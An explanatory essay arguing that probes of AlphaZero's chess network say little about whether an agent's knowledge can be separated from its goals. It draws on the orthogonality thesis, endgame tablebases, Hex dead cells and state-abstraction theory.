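# Why board games are a weak test of whether an agent's knowledge can be separated from its goals

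## Orthogonality, separable knowledge and game-playing agents

AlphaZero is a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. It was given the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that in chess AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and that the finished version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) found that many human chess concepts could be read from the chess network's internal activity. These ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop on its way to the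 last rank), to broad ones, such as the safety of the king.

AlphaZero's only goal was to win, and nobody taught it how people think about chess, yet it came to encode concepts that chess players use. One might infer that knowledge of a domain takes much the same form whatever the learner's goal, and that one could replace an agent's goal without changing its knowledge. That would matter for a long-running debate in AI safety over whether a very intelligent system could have any goal at all, including a harmful or pointless one, or whether intelligence tends to come with particular goals.

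The inference has a gap, because chess is a small, closed world in which almost any fact about a position has some bearing on who will win. Training a network to predict the winner would therefore fill it with facts about the board even if it learned nothing beyond what its goal required. Some of what researchers find there may be goal-general knowledge, meaning information about the world in a form that serves many goals, including goals the agent never trained on. Some may be value-shaped features, which exist and take the form they do because they help to predict or obtain the trained reward. Finding a familiar concept in the network does not show which of the two it is. It therefore leaves open the question of goal–knowledge separability, the degree to which an agent can keep and reuse what it has learned about its world when its goal changes.

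### How AlphaZero and MuZero work, and what a probe does

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in the board position, laid out as a stack of grids based only on the rules of the game, and produces two outputs. The policy output gives every move a probability. The value output is a single number estimating how the game will end, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and +1 is a win. Silver and colleagues write this as (p, v) = f_θ(s), where f is the network, θ its adjustable weights, s the position, p the move probabilities and v the value.

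The program looks ahead by sampling, using Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates several hundred lines of play from the current position. In each line, it favours moves that the network gives a high probability, moves that led to good values in earlier lines, and moves it has rarely tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and that estimate helps determine the next line. The search recommends the moves it visited most often.

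To train, the program plays both sides of a game with this search. At the end it has, for each position, the final result z and the search's recommendations π. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the gap between the predicted and actual results. The second grows as the network's move probabilities diverge from those of the search, and the third penalizes large weights. No term rewards an accurate representation of the board for its own sake. As the network improves, the next round of search becomes stronger and gives the network better targets, and this cycle continues for 700,000 training steps.

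The search also has to work out which position follows from each move, and the programmers gave AlphaZero the rules for that. The rules serve as a perfect world model, a model that predicts how each action changes the environment, but AlphaZero did not learn them. The learned part is the network, which represents and evaluates the current position. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), points out that a chess network cannot play Go well.

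MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learns its own model of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three functions that make up this model. A representation function turns the observed board into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A prediction function predicts a policy and a value from each hidden state. The search runs through hidden states instead of board positions. In training, MuZero runs the model five moves ahead along games it has already played and adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted policies, values and rewards match those that the search and the games produced. In a board game, the only reward is the final result.

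MuZero's training does not require its hidden state to resemble the board, or even to hold enough information to reconstruct it. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". Trained this way, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. A model can evidently support superhuman play when it is trained to be accurate only about moves and results. Researchers call models value-equivalent if they agree on values, even if they differ in other ways.

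Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what a network encodes. They run the network on a large set of positions and record the activations, the numbers its units produce, at one layer. They label each position with a concept, such as a king-safety score. Then, without changing the network, they fit a weighted sum of the activations to the labels, concept ≈ w · a + b, and test the fit on positions they held back. If this simple formula recovers the concept, the layer holds that information in an easily readable form.

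McGrath and colleagues ran such probes at every block of the chess network and at many points in its training. They compared the results with probes on the raw input, because if a probe can read a concept directly from the board, finding it in the network doesn't show that the network computed anything. They also concede that probing measures correlation, not causation. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not why training put it there.

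### Natural abstractions

One enthusiastic interpretation of the chess findings is easy to take too far. Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, a one-minute post on the AI Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety researchers), saw interesting implications in them for the natural abstractions hypothesis. The alignment researcher John Wentworth developed this hypothesis, which is roughly that the world itself favours certain summaries. Most of the detail in any system has little effect at a distance, so a fairly small amount of information is enough to predict the system's effects elsewhere. Many different kinds of learner should therefore settle on about the same summaries, and ordinary human concepts such as "tree" or "temperature" should be based on them too. If so, people have a better chance of understanding what goes on inside an AI system.

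Mini claims that AlphaZero, with no human data, learned fairly interpretable abstractions for chess. In the post, Mini does not discuss goals, mention the orthogonality thesis, or suggest that AlphaZero could use its concepts for anything but winning. Mini adds in a footnote that the result "isn't that surprising" because chess is "somewhat of a toy example", though the experiments still provide some evidence.

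The result is some evidence for natural abstractions. McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero because earlier networks with human-like concepts had learned from human data, which might alone explain why they had those concepts. AlphaZero learned without human data, so that explanation doesn't apply to it. Its training and hardware are also very different from a grandmaster's.

But the people who came up with king safety and mobility (roughly, how many moves a player's pieces have) were trying to win at chess, just as AlphaZero was, and they kept those ideas because they helped. The comparison therefore shows two very different learners converging when both have the same goal. It does not include a learner with another goal on the same board, such as making the game last as long as possible. Perhaps the summaries that help with winning would help with nearly any goal. The natural abstractions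 hypothesis gives some reason to expect that, but the expectation then rests on the hypothesis, which AlphaZero has not tested.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The debate about goals starts with *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which named the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, an AI could be highly intelligent and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

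Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a goal of one's choosing.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any tractable goal (one an agent could feasibly work out how to pursue), some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, and that the only difficulty it faces is that of the goal itself.

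Yudkowsky argues for this with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered to pay people a fortune for every paperclip they made. People would have no special trouble planning how to make a great many, because the questions involved are ordinary factual ones, such as how many paperclips a given plan would yield. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the claim covers the whole space of possible designs, and that a particular architecture may suit some goals badly. One example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals can only concern its own sensory data.

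Discussions of the thesis tend to run three claims together:

- **Existence:** for each goal, a capable agent with that goal is possible.
- **Construction:** engineers could build a capable agent for whichever goal they chose.
- **Goal-swapping:** one could replace the goal of a single running agent, and the agent would go on using what it already knows.

In his footnote, Bostrom distinguishes the claim that an agent with a given goal could exist from the claim that it could be built. The existence claim also differs logically from the claim that an agent's goals can be swapped. The existence claim is that for every goal g there is some agent A that pursues it (∀g ∃A). The goal-swapping claim is that there is some agent A that will pursue any goal g it receives (∃A ∀g). Goal-swapping implies existence, because a single swappable agent would serve as the example for every goal. The converse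 doesn't hold, because the existence claim would also be true if each goal had its own specialist agent, useless for every other goal.

Stuart Armstrong relied on this connection in *General purpose intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis. According to the summary quoted in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, he held that anyone who denies the thesis must also believe that nobody can repurpose a superintelligent AI's planning abilities.

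*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is mainly about a different confusion, between whether intelligent agents with alien goals are possible and whether they are likely. Some readers even take the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. In an informal poll for the post, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that the two have no relationship or only an extremely weak one, although in a differently worded poll 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility alone. How likely various goals are depends on what people build and how they train it, and experiments on chess networks are of little help in estimating that.

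### The cost of a replaceable goal

Beren Millidge's essay *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality "in design", the ability to construct an AI for any goal, from orthogonality "at runtime", the ability of one AI to switch between goals while operating. Millidge argues that the drawbacks of runtime orthogonality usually outweigh its benefits.

The argument starts from an agent whose goal would be trivial to swap. This agent has a world model that predicts consequences, a reward function that scores them, and a planner that looks for the plan with the best score. If the reward function is replaced, the other two parts work as before. But the agent needs a lot of computation because it has to plan from scratch at every step. Practical systems avoid this by learning a policy or a value function, which in effect stores the results of planning for direct use. Those results are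 specific to one reward function, so a policy that does well under reward A may do very badly under reward B.

Training an agent end to end on its reward takes the specialization further. The agent then learns only what bears on that reward, and it cannot later recover what it ignored. To be able to pursue any goal later, it would have to learn and store information it has no present use for, to serve an enormous range of goals it will probably never have. Millidge concludes that full separation of knowledge from goals is one end of a trade-off curve, and that humans and deep learning systems both lie short of that end.

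AlphaZero's knowledge is also only partly separable from its goal. Its rules and search procedure would still work under a different goal, such as losing, because one could score finished games differently and search as before. The network's move probabilities and position evaluations would not carry over, because both were learned for winning, and the search depends heavily on them. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and relied on the network to make up the difference. So the parts of AlphaZero that are clearly independent of its goal are the parts programmers wrote. It is an open question how much of the network below its outputs would be useful to a player with a different goal. With MuZero, even the rules may not be separable, because it learned its own version of them while training to win.

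Several readers objected that Millidge had criticized the wrong claim. One commenter replied that, under the thesis, intelligence and goals need not be bound together, though they could be in many systems. Another, commenting on a link to *Orthogonality is expensive* on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that Millidge had reversed the quantifiers of the familiar thesis, under which a dangerous industrial control system could exist even if nobody could make one by giving a friendly AI a new goal. Millidge partly conceded and suggested "well factoredness" as a better name for the property.

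The objectors are right about the wording of the thesis. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both state it as an existence claim, which arguments about practicality do not refute. But a further reply on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a fair point about how people use the thesis. The commenter argued that the thesis is trivially true as an existence claim, whereas a common argument for AI catastrophe has a simple AI pick up a silly goal and keep it while growing vastly more intelligent. That argument does need a kind of separability within one continuing agent, whose knowledge changes while its goal stays the same. The other commenter answered that disaster could follow just as well if the goal shifted a little along the way.

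### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Millidge treats separation as possible but resource-intensive, whereas Jessica Taylor doubts that agents can be divided into beliefs and values at all. Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that growing intelligence changes an agent's values without bringing all agents into agreement, and that some components of an agent are neither purely belief-like nor purely value-like. Taylor rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view, which Taylor calls diagonality, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

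One of Taylor's arguments is that an agent has to express its goal in the concepts it uses to understand the world, and those concepts change as it learns. A goal about paperclips makes sense at a human level of understanding, but an agent that had come to describe everything in terms of fundamental physics would need to decide what counts as a paperclip. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating an old goal into new concepts.

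Another argument is that probability and utility can stand in for each other. Take an agent that chooses the action a with the highest expected utility,

Σ_w P(w) · U(r(a, w))

where P(w) is the probability it gives to the world being w, and U(r(a, w)) is how much it values the outcome of a in that world. Now pick some condition, double the probability of every world in which it holds, and rescale so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Then halve the utility of every outcome in those worlds. The doubling and the halving cancel, every action's score changes by the same factor, and the altered agent chooses exactly as the original did. An observer who sees only the choices cannot say which of the two agents made them, and so cannot say how much of the behaviour comes from belief and how much from value.

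Taylor presents the case as intuitive, not rigorous, and guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, while admitting that it is unclear what the number would measure. The arguments hardly count against the weak form of the thesis, since Taylor accepts that something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible, but they do count against treating separability as a yes-or-no property. If Taylor is right, changing an agent's goal should leave some of its knowledge usable and disturb the rest, in proportions that would have to be measured. The duality argument suggests that watching an agent pursue the one goal it has always had would not be enough to measure them.

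### What a separability test can show

An experiment on separability bears directly on goal-swapping, but it can only support the existence claim, not refute it. If a trained agent keeps its knowledge under a new goal, it is a small working example of one body of knowledge serving several goals, though only for the goals and level of skill in the experiment. If the agent loses all its knowledge, the existence claim could still be true, because someone could train a fresh agent for the new goal. DeepMind trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess, shogi and Go in this way, although the board and the rules changed along with the goal.

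The strong form is more open to challenge because of how Yudkowsky argues for it. The paperclip story is persuasive because people can apply what they already know to a purpose they had never considered, so its example of separable knowledge is human knowledge. One example is enough for a claim about possible designs, and a chess network that couldn't apply its knowledge to a new purpose would not be a counterexample. It would, however, be evidence that an agent can reach superhuman skill without this flexibility, which matters for forecasting how real systems will behave.

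To test whether an agent's knowledge can be separated from its goals, the experimenter has to hold the world fixed, change the goal, and compare the old agent with one that starts from nothing. A list of concepts found in the agent's network is not enough. The new goal has to depend on reward-irrelevant facts, which are true facts about the environment that made no difference to the reward the agent could obtain before. If it depends on the same facts as the old goal, an agent that learned only what its first reward required would pass, and Millidge's point about discarded information would go untested. It is not obvious that a board game, where the reward is the result, has many reward-irrelevant facts.

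## How much of a board position bears on winning

The objection to the chess evidence assumes that almost any fact about a position bears on who wins. Most chess players would probably agree, but "bears on who wins" can mean at least three things, and the assumption is much more plausible under some of these meanings than others.

A fact has *exact relevance* in a position if changing it alone would change the exact game value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. It has *reachable relevance* if changing it would change the exact value of some position that could still arise, even if it doesn't affect the current position's value. It has *predictive relevance* for a player who cannot search to the end of the game if knowing it improves that player's estimate of the result.

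AlphaZero's training pushed its network towards good estimates of the result, mostly in positions far too complicated to search to the end. So a critic who wants to explain the network's concepts as by-products of learning to win needs the features of a position to help predict the result. It still makes sense to start with exact relevance, which is whether a feature affects the result under perfect play, because in small endings one can look up the answer.

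### A rook ending

Chess tablebases store the exact value of every position with a given set of pieces. Programmers build them by working backwards from checkmate, but the work grows so fast with each added piece that only endings with few pieces are feasible. The chess site Lichess describes a partial tablebase for eight pieces, whereas a game starts with 32.

One of the smallest tablebases is Bain and van Hoff's *Chess Endgame Database for White King and Rook against Black King (KRK)* (1994). It lists 28,056 positions with Black to move. White wins 25,260 of them and the other 2,796 are draws.

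White wins with its king on b1 and rook on g7 against a Black king on e5, with Black to move. If only the White king's position changes, White still wins from all 54 squares the rules allow. But if the White king stays on b1 and the rook is on f6 instead, Black takes the unprotected rook and the game is a draw. The same happens with the rook on any of the eight squares next to the Black king, while White wins with it on any of the other 54 squares open to it.

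The White king's square matters, though, when the rook is on f6. A king on g6 protects the rook, and White wins again. The same fact can decide the result in one position and be irrelevant in another that differs by a single piece.

The draws in this ending are all positions in which Black can take the rook at once, apart from a few stalemates, where Black has no legal move but is not in check. Once a player knows whether Black can take the rook, they learn almost nothing more about the exact value from the rest of the position. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all 28,056 positions are equally likely, identifying one takes about 14.8 bits, while learning its exact value supplies 0.47 of a bit. Even in an ending where wins, draws and losses were equally common, the exact value would supply only about 1.6 bits, because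 it can only be one of three things.

Exact relevance is more common in endings where wins and draws are more evenly balanced. In a table that a programmer posted in the forum thread *Endgame tablebase generation for newbies*, White wins about two-thirds of positions with a king and pawn against a king. Suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e4, and Black's king is on e7. White wins if it is Black's turn, but the game is a draw if it is White's. If all three pieces are one rank further up the board, White wins whoever moves first. Whose turn it is therefore has exact relevance near the boundary between a win and a draw, but not a short way inside the winning region. Nobody knows the exact value of most middlegame positions, so we can't say how much of chess lies near that boundary.

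Reachable relevance is a much easier condition to meet. The White king's square made no difference with the rook on g7, but a few moves later the rook might be next to the Black king, and then the White king's square would matter. Any single line of play, however foolish, is enough to meet the condition. Nearly everything on a chessboard therefore meets it, so the premise is true but reveals little about what a player needs to know.

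### Estimating the result without searching to the end

Predictive relevance needs a more careful definition. Let Z be the result of the game, B the information a player already uses (the count of pieces on each side, say), and F some further fact. The standard measure of what F adds is the conditional mutual information:

I(F; Z | B) = H(Z | B) − H(Z | B, F)

Here H(Z | B) is the average uncertainty about the result, in bits, for someone who knows B, and H(Z | B, F) is the uncertainty that remains after they also learn F. The fact F helps predict the result if the difference is above zero.

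The measure works as long as B is only a summary of the position. But a chess player can see the whole board, and if B is the whole board, the measure is zero for every fact about it. For example, whether Black can take the rook follows from where the pieces stand, so it adds no information to a complete list of their locations. Yet a player who has overlooked the threat to the rook would still find it useful to be told.

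The measure fails because it takes no account of the work needed to extract information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted military messages in code. They have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, even if nobody on the other side can read them. The remedy is to fix a set V of predictors that the player is able to compute, and to measure uncertainty by the best of those:

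H_V(Z | B) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Z | B)

I_V(F → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, F)

The conditional form in the second line comes from *Conditional probing* by Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021). To measure what a language model's layer reveals about a word's part of speech beyond what the word alone reveals, they trained one predictor on the word and another on both the word and the layer's activity, then took the difference between their scores. The same procedure would work for a fact about a board. One would train a predictor of results on B and another on both B and F, then measure how much the second improves on the first.

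In the rook ending, let B be the coordinates of the three pieces and let V contain only predictors based on a weighted sum of those coordinates. No weighted sum can test whether two pieces are next to each other, so a player limited to V gains a good deal from being told that Black can take the rook. If that test is added to V, the gain disappears, although neither the position nor the fact has changed. Predictive relevance therefore depends on the player as well as the fact. It also depends on which positions come up, because the uncertainties are averages over those positions.

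A player with unlimited time is at the far end of the scale. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes. A short program could play perfectly by trying every line to the end, if it could run long enough. AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of weights, even though it learned from only the rules and a training procedure that is also short to describe. According to the paper, the extra information comes from computation, and a learner needs that information because it cannot complete the exhaustive search.

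Finzi and colleagues compare this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. An observer with enough computing power can predict the grid by applying the rule repeatedly. An observer with less has to learn about the shapes that emerge, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid, and what happens when they collide. King safety and mobility are plausibly the chess equivalent of gliders. They are of no use to a perfect player but nearly indispensable to one who must judge a position at a glance. Finzi and colleagues offer this as an argument about AlphaZero and did not measure how much information its weights hold.

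Another reason predictive relevance is so much broader than exact relevance in practice is that AlphaZero's network learned to predict the results of games that were actually played, and players do not always convert a theoretical win. *Chess endgame statistics*, a web page on tablebase results, describes a 1978 game in which the grandmaster Walter Browne played a queen against the computer Belle's rook. Browne had a forced win throughout but gave up after 45 moves because he could not finish before the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move took effect. Anything that makes a win harder to carry out can therefore help predict the result of a game.

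Bain and van Hoff's table also records how many moves White needs to force checkmate, from 0 to 16. If we again assume equally likely positions and count a draw as one more outcome, this number carries about 3.5 bits, over seven times as much as the value alone. With the rook on g7, the White king's square made no difference to the value, but it does affect how long the win takes, because White needs the king to help force checkmate. That would matter to a beginner with fifty moves to finish.

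In a chess middlegame, almost every visible fact about the position probably shifts the odds of winning a little. For example, if Black's h-pawn has moved one square, that may give the king an escape from a back-rank checkmate thirty moves later. This is an argument from how chess works rather than a measurement, and the effects may be very small. Many facts also overlap, so a player who knows some of them gains almost nothing from the others. A network with limited capacity could leave out the others with little loss.

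### The ladder of state abstractions

An agent that ignores a fact treats positions that differ only in that fact as the same. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a grouping a state abstraction and have worked out which groupings are safe. Walsh, Li and Littman use five kinds in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, ranging from the strictest, which merges the fewest states, to the loosest. They had set out these five kinds in a 2006 paper.

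One can place chess positions on this ladder by treating a perfect opponent as part of the environment and counting any move that preserves the position's exact value as a best move. The rook examples below have the White king on b1, the rook on g7 and White to move. The pawn example has the White king on e5, a pawn on e4 and White to move.

| What the grouped states share | Chess positions in the same group |
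|---|---|
| Dynamics: each action brings the same reward and the same chance of reaching each group | Positions that differ only in which White knight began the game on b1 |
| The value of every action, under every policy | Hardly any more, since some foolish way of playing on would separate them |
| The value of every action, under the best policy | Rook ending with the Black king on d4 or d5: every White move keeps the win in both |
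| A best action and its value | Rook ending with the Black king on d4 or f5: rook to a7 wins in both, but rook to g5 wins only in the first |
| A best action, but not its value | Pawn ending with the Black king on e7 (a draw) or a8 (a win): king to d5 is as good as any move in both |

The rook ending with the Black king on d4 or f5 shows a weakness of exact relevance as a measure. White is winning in both positions, so the difference between the two squares is irrelevant by this measure. But a White player who ignored it might move the rook to g5 when the king is on f5, and lose the rook. Even perfect play therefore needs facts that do not change the value of the current position. Keeping a winning position at every move is also not enough, since White could do that for a long time by moving the rook back and forth without making progress.

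Walsh and colleagues list what each grouping guarantees. With every grouping except the loosest, an agent that plans with the merged states will find a policy that is also best in the original world. Fewer groupings guarantee this for an agent that learns by trial and error. Q-learning, a standard method that updates an estimate of each action's value after every step, will reach the best policy with the three strictest groupings. With the next strictest, it may never settle unless the agent gathers its experience under a fixed policy, and with the loosest it can settle on a bad policy.

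They also describe a small grid world with four variables: the agent's coordinates X and Y, a Color and a Counter. The agent can raise the Color, for a penalty that depends on the Color's current setting, or raise the Counter, for a fixed penalty. A grouping of states that preserves the best policy's action values must include X, Y and Color. X and Y are enough to preserve a best action and its value, and X alone is enough to preserve only a best action.

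None of these groupings needs the Counter, not even the strictest. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) defines the strictest grouping as one that puts two states together if their rewards match and their transitions *between groups* match. States that differ only in the Counter qualify, because the Counter affects no reward and no other variable. The "same dynamics" requirement therefore covers only the dynamics that can eventually affect the reward, not a complete world model. Value equivalence, which compares models instead of states, is more permissive still. If the agent were later given the goal of setting the Counter to 3, an abstraction built for its old goal would not help, however strict it was.

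The Counter is a fact that the agent can observe and change but that has no effect on its reward. How well board games test whether knowledge can be separated from goals depends on whether they have anything like it.

### Reward-irrelevant facts in board games

Hex is the clearest case. Two players take turns colouring hexagonal cells on a board, and the first to join their own two sides with an unbroken chain wins. There are no draws. *Captured-Reversible Moves and Star Decomposition Domination in Hex* (Henderson and Hayward, 2013) gives the standard definition of a dead cell. An empty cell is live if there is some way to fill the whole board in which switching that cell's colour would switch the winner, and dead otherwise.

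So either player can colour a dead cell without affecting the outcome, and it stays dead for as long as it is empty, whatever happens elsewhere. Its colour has neither exact nor reachable relevance. A live cell's colour can matter later even if it doesn't matter now. If one player would win no matter who moved next, either side could add a stone on any empty cell and that player would still win if they moved next. Many cells in such a position can therefore be live without any one of them having exact relevance.

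Knowing that a cell is dead is useful, even though knowing its colour is not. Playing there amounts to passing, and in Hex an extra move never hurts and often helps. Henderson and Hayward note that a player with a winning strategy always has one that avoids dead cells, so a program can leave them out of its search. Recognizing them can be hard, because it means deciding whether a point lies on a minimal path between two others. That problem is NP-complete for networks in general (no known method is fast in every case), although its difficulty for actual Hex positions is unknown. Programs rely on local patterns that guarantee a cell is dead. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues probed an AlphaZero agent for Hex concepts and classed dead cells as a "negative" concept, one about where not to move.

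So a dead cell has a status that helps predict the result and a colour that does not affect it. The colour could still be a clue, because a player who puts a stone on a cell that is already dead wastes a move, and people who waste moves tend to lose. Conditional information includes such clues as well as causes. This clue should be weak when a program plays against itself, but a network trained to predict results could in principle learn facts that do not affect them.

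Go has larger regions with the same property. Players surround territory, and late in the game many areas are settled, meaning neither side can change who will own them. The arrangement of doomed stones inside a settled area usually does not affect the score. One exception is when a threat there gains a player time in a "ko", a fight in which the rules forbid immediate recapture. AlphaZero's reward also depended only on who won, not on the margin. If one side is thirty points ahead near the end, who owns a five-point corner may not affect the reward, even while the players can still fight over it.

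In chess, the best examples of facts that don't bear on winning are about the past. If White has knights on d2 and f3, it doesn't matter which of them began on b1, because the two move identically. Nor does it matter whether Black lost a bishop before a rook or a rook before a bishop, provided the same position results. Some history does matter. A king or rook that has moved can no longer take part in castling, and the time of the last capture can matter because the fifty-move count restarts at each capture. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Endgame Tablebases* describes one system of tablebase values that counts a win as a draw if White would need more than fifty moves to reach the next capture or pawn move.

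The chess examples are of little use for testing AlphaZero, however, because its input barely includes the facts they depend on. The network receives the squares occupied by each type of piece, with a short run of recent positions, and nothing marks one knight as the knight from b1. A probe that failed to find the knight's origin would show only that the network never received that information. A useful test needs a fact that is visible in the input but irrelevant to the reward. Board games offer few such facts beyond dead cells in Hex and settled areas in Go.

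### Kitchens, cities and closed games

By contrast, a robot making tea in an ordinary kitchen needs to know where the kettle, the tap, the tea and a cup are, and perhaps whether someone is standing in the way. It doesn't need to know when the flour expires, which drawer holds the string, what is written on the calendar or how many forks there are. The robot could learn all of this by looking, and each fact would matter for some other task in the same room. Similarly, a courier crossing a city needs to know which roads are closed or one-way, but not the price of bread or the number of floors in each building.

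Knowing where a piece of string is in a kitchen adds practically nothing to an estimate of whether someone will make tea there. The string could ruin the tea through some unlikely chain of events, but nothing in the kitchen is trying to bring that about. In a board game, an opponent looks for exactly the unlikely sequence in which a misplaced pawn loses the game, so remote possibilities matter much more on a chessboard than in a kitchen. Game designers also leave out anything that plays no part in the game, whereas nobody designed the contents of a city around one courier's route.

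Not every fact about a board position bears on the result under perfect play. In a decided position, most single facts can change without changing that result, and a few cannot affect it at all. But such facts can still help a limited player estimate the result. This weaker claim is the one that applies to AlphaZero's network, and it is enough to explain why the network represents piece counts, mobility and king safety.

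If a network learned facts only because they help it predict results and choose moves, it should represent the most helpful facts most clearly. It should also tend to stop representing a cell's colour once the cell is dead, meaning that its colour can no longer affect the result. If the network represented irrelevant facts just as clearly, in a form that went beyond copying its input, the reward alone would be a poor explanation for them.

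## What probes for human concepts in AlphaZero can distinguish

In a 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero's chess network for about 200 human concepts. Nearly all of these concepts help predict who will win, so the results are a poor guide to whether the network's knowledge is goal-general.

### How the chess study worked

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. A function for whether a player has both bishops returns 1 or 0, while a mobility score can take many values. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, which evaluates a position by adding up hand-written terms for features such as pawn structure, mobility, threats and space. These concepts come from 13 basic terms, which Stockfish scores separately for each side and for different phases of the game.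 They programmed another 116 concepts, including forks, pins, isolated pawns and whether a player can capture the enemy queen.

The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive, with duplicates removed. A typical probe was trained on 100,000 positions and tested on 30,000 others. Because the same positions were used for every saved version of the network, any change in a probe's accuracy between two versions had to come from the network.

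The network has 20 blocks, each of which outputs 16,384 activations. Writing a for the activations, w for a probe's weights and b for a constant, the researchers fitted each probe by minimizing

average of (w · a + b − concept)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

Each probe is trained to minimize its error plus a penalty on its weights. The penalty drives most of the weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also converts the weighted sum of activations into a probability. The researchers kept the probes simple because a more powerful probe might compute the concept itself from the positions of the pieces.

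They compared their results with probes on the raw input. They also trained probes to predict random numbers assigned to the positions, to check that a probe would not succeed with just any labels.

### Which concepts appeared, and where

For numerical concepts, McGrath and colleagues report r², which is 1 if the probe is perfect and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score, which combines all its terms. Accuracy began to climb after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² was above 0.75 after 10 blocks. Many other concepts began to be readable at around 32,000 steps, in the same period as the network settled on standard openings. A second training run gave very similar results.

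Some of these concepts are hard to compute, such as whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn. Probes detect this more accurately with each successive block, through the whole network. The network was evidently computing the opponent's possible moves, as well as its own, before any search began.

Probes for threats, for Stockfish's material score and for "imbalance" (Stockfish's score for the mix of pieces on each side) did best in early blocks and much worse in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either used this information and then discarded it, or re-encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The decline doesn't show that the network drops whatever doesn't matter for winning, because material matters more than almost anything else. A plainer material count, with a fixed number of points for each piece, became easier to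 read in later blocks.

A few concepts, many of them involving pawns, never became readable. One example is the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as their only bishop. The penalty on the probe's weights may be part of the reason, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces and information about them may be spread over more activations. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

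McGrath and colleagues also asked how the concepts relate to the network's value output v. They computed the concepts from each position, without using the network's activations, and fitted

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

where c is the list of concept values and tanh keeps the estimate between −1 and 1. When c held only the differences in piece counts, the weights approached the values that beginners learn, such as three pawns for a knight, after 128,000 steps. With six broader Stockfish terms, material began to matter at 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000. Space had a small weight and imbalance almost none.

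King safety and mobility became useful for predicting AlphaZero's evaluations at about the time probes could first read them, as one would expect of value-shaped features. But the network was getting better at nearly everything in this period, and the regression doesn't show that the value output uses the activations the probes read.

In 12 of the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off, the probe was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a capture like this because Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The network's version of the concept therefore differs from the human-written one where AlphaZero's search requires a different evaluation. This is slight evidence,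 from a single concept, that training for the game's result shaped the form of the feature.

### What the study set out to show

McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether trying to understand a superhuman network in human terms is worthwhile, not whether knowledge is independent of goals. They argue that if they had found no match with human concepts, further investigation would have been unlikely to be useful. Researchers still value the study for this reason. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes AlphaZero as an ideal independent test because nobody trained it on human data.

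There is strong evidence that AlphaZero's trained network at least partly computes many human chess concepts, because they were easier to read from the network than from its input. This result was not guaranteed. Nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded it for resembling a person, and a network might predict results very well through calculations that no chess player would recognize.

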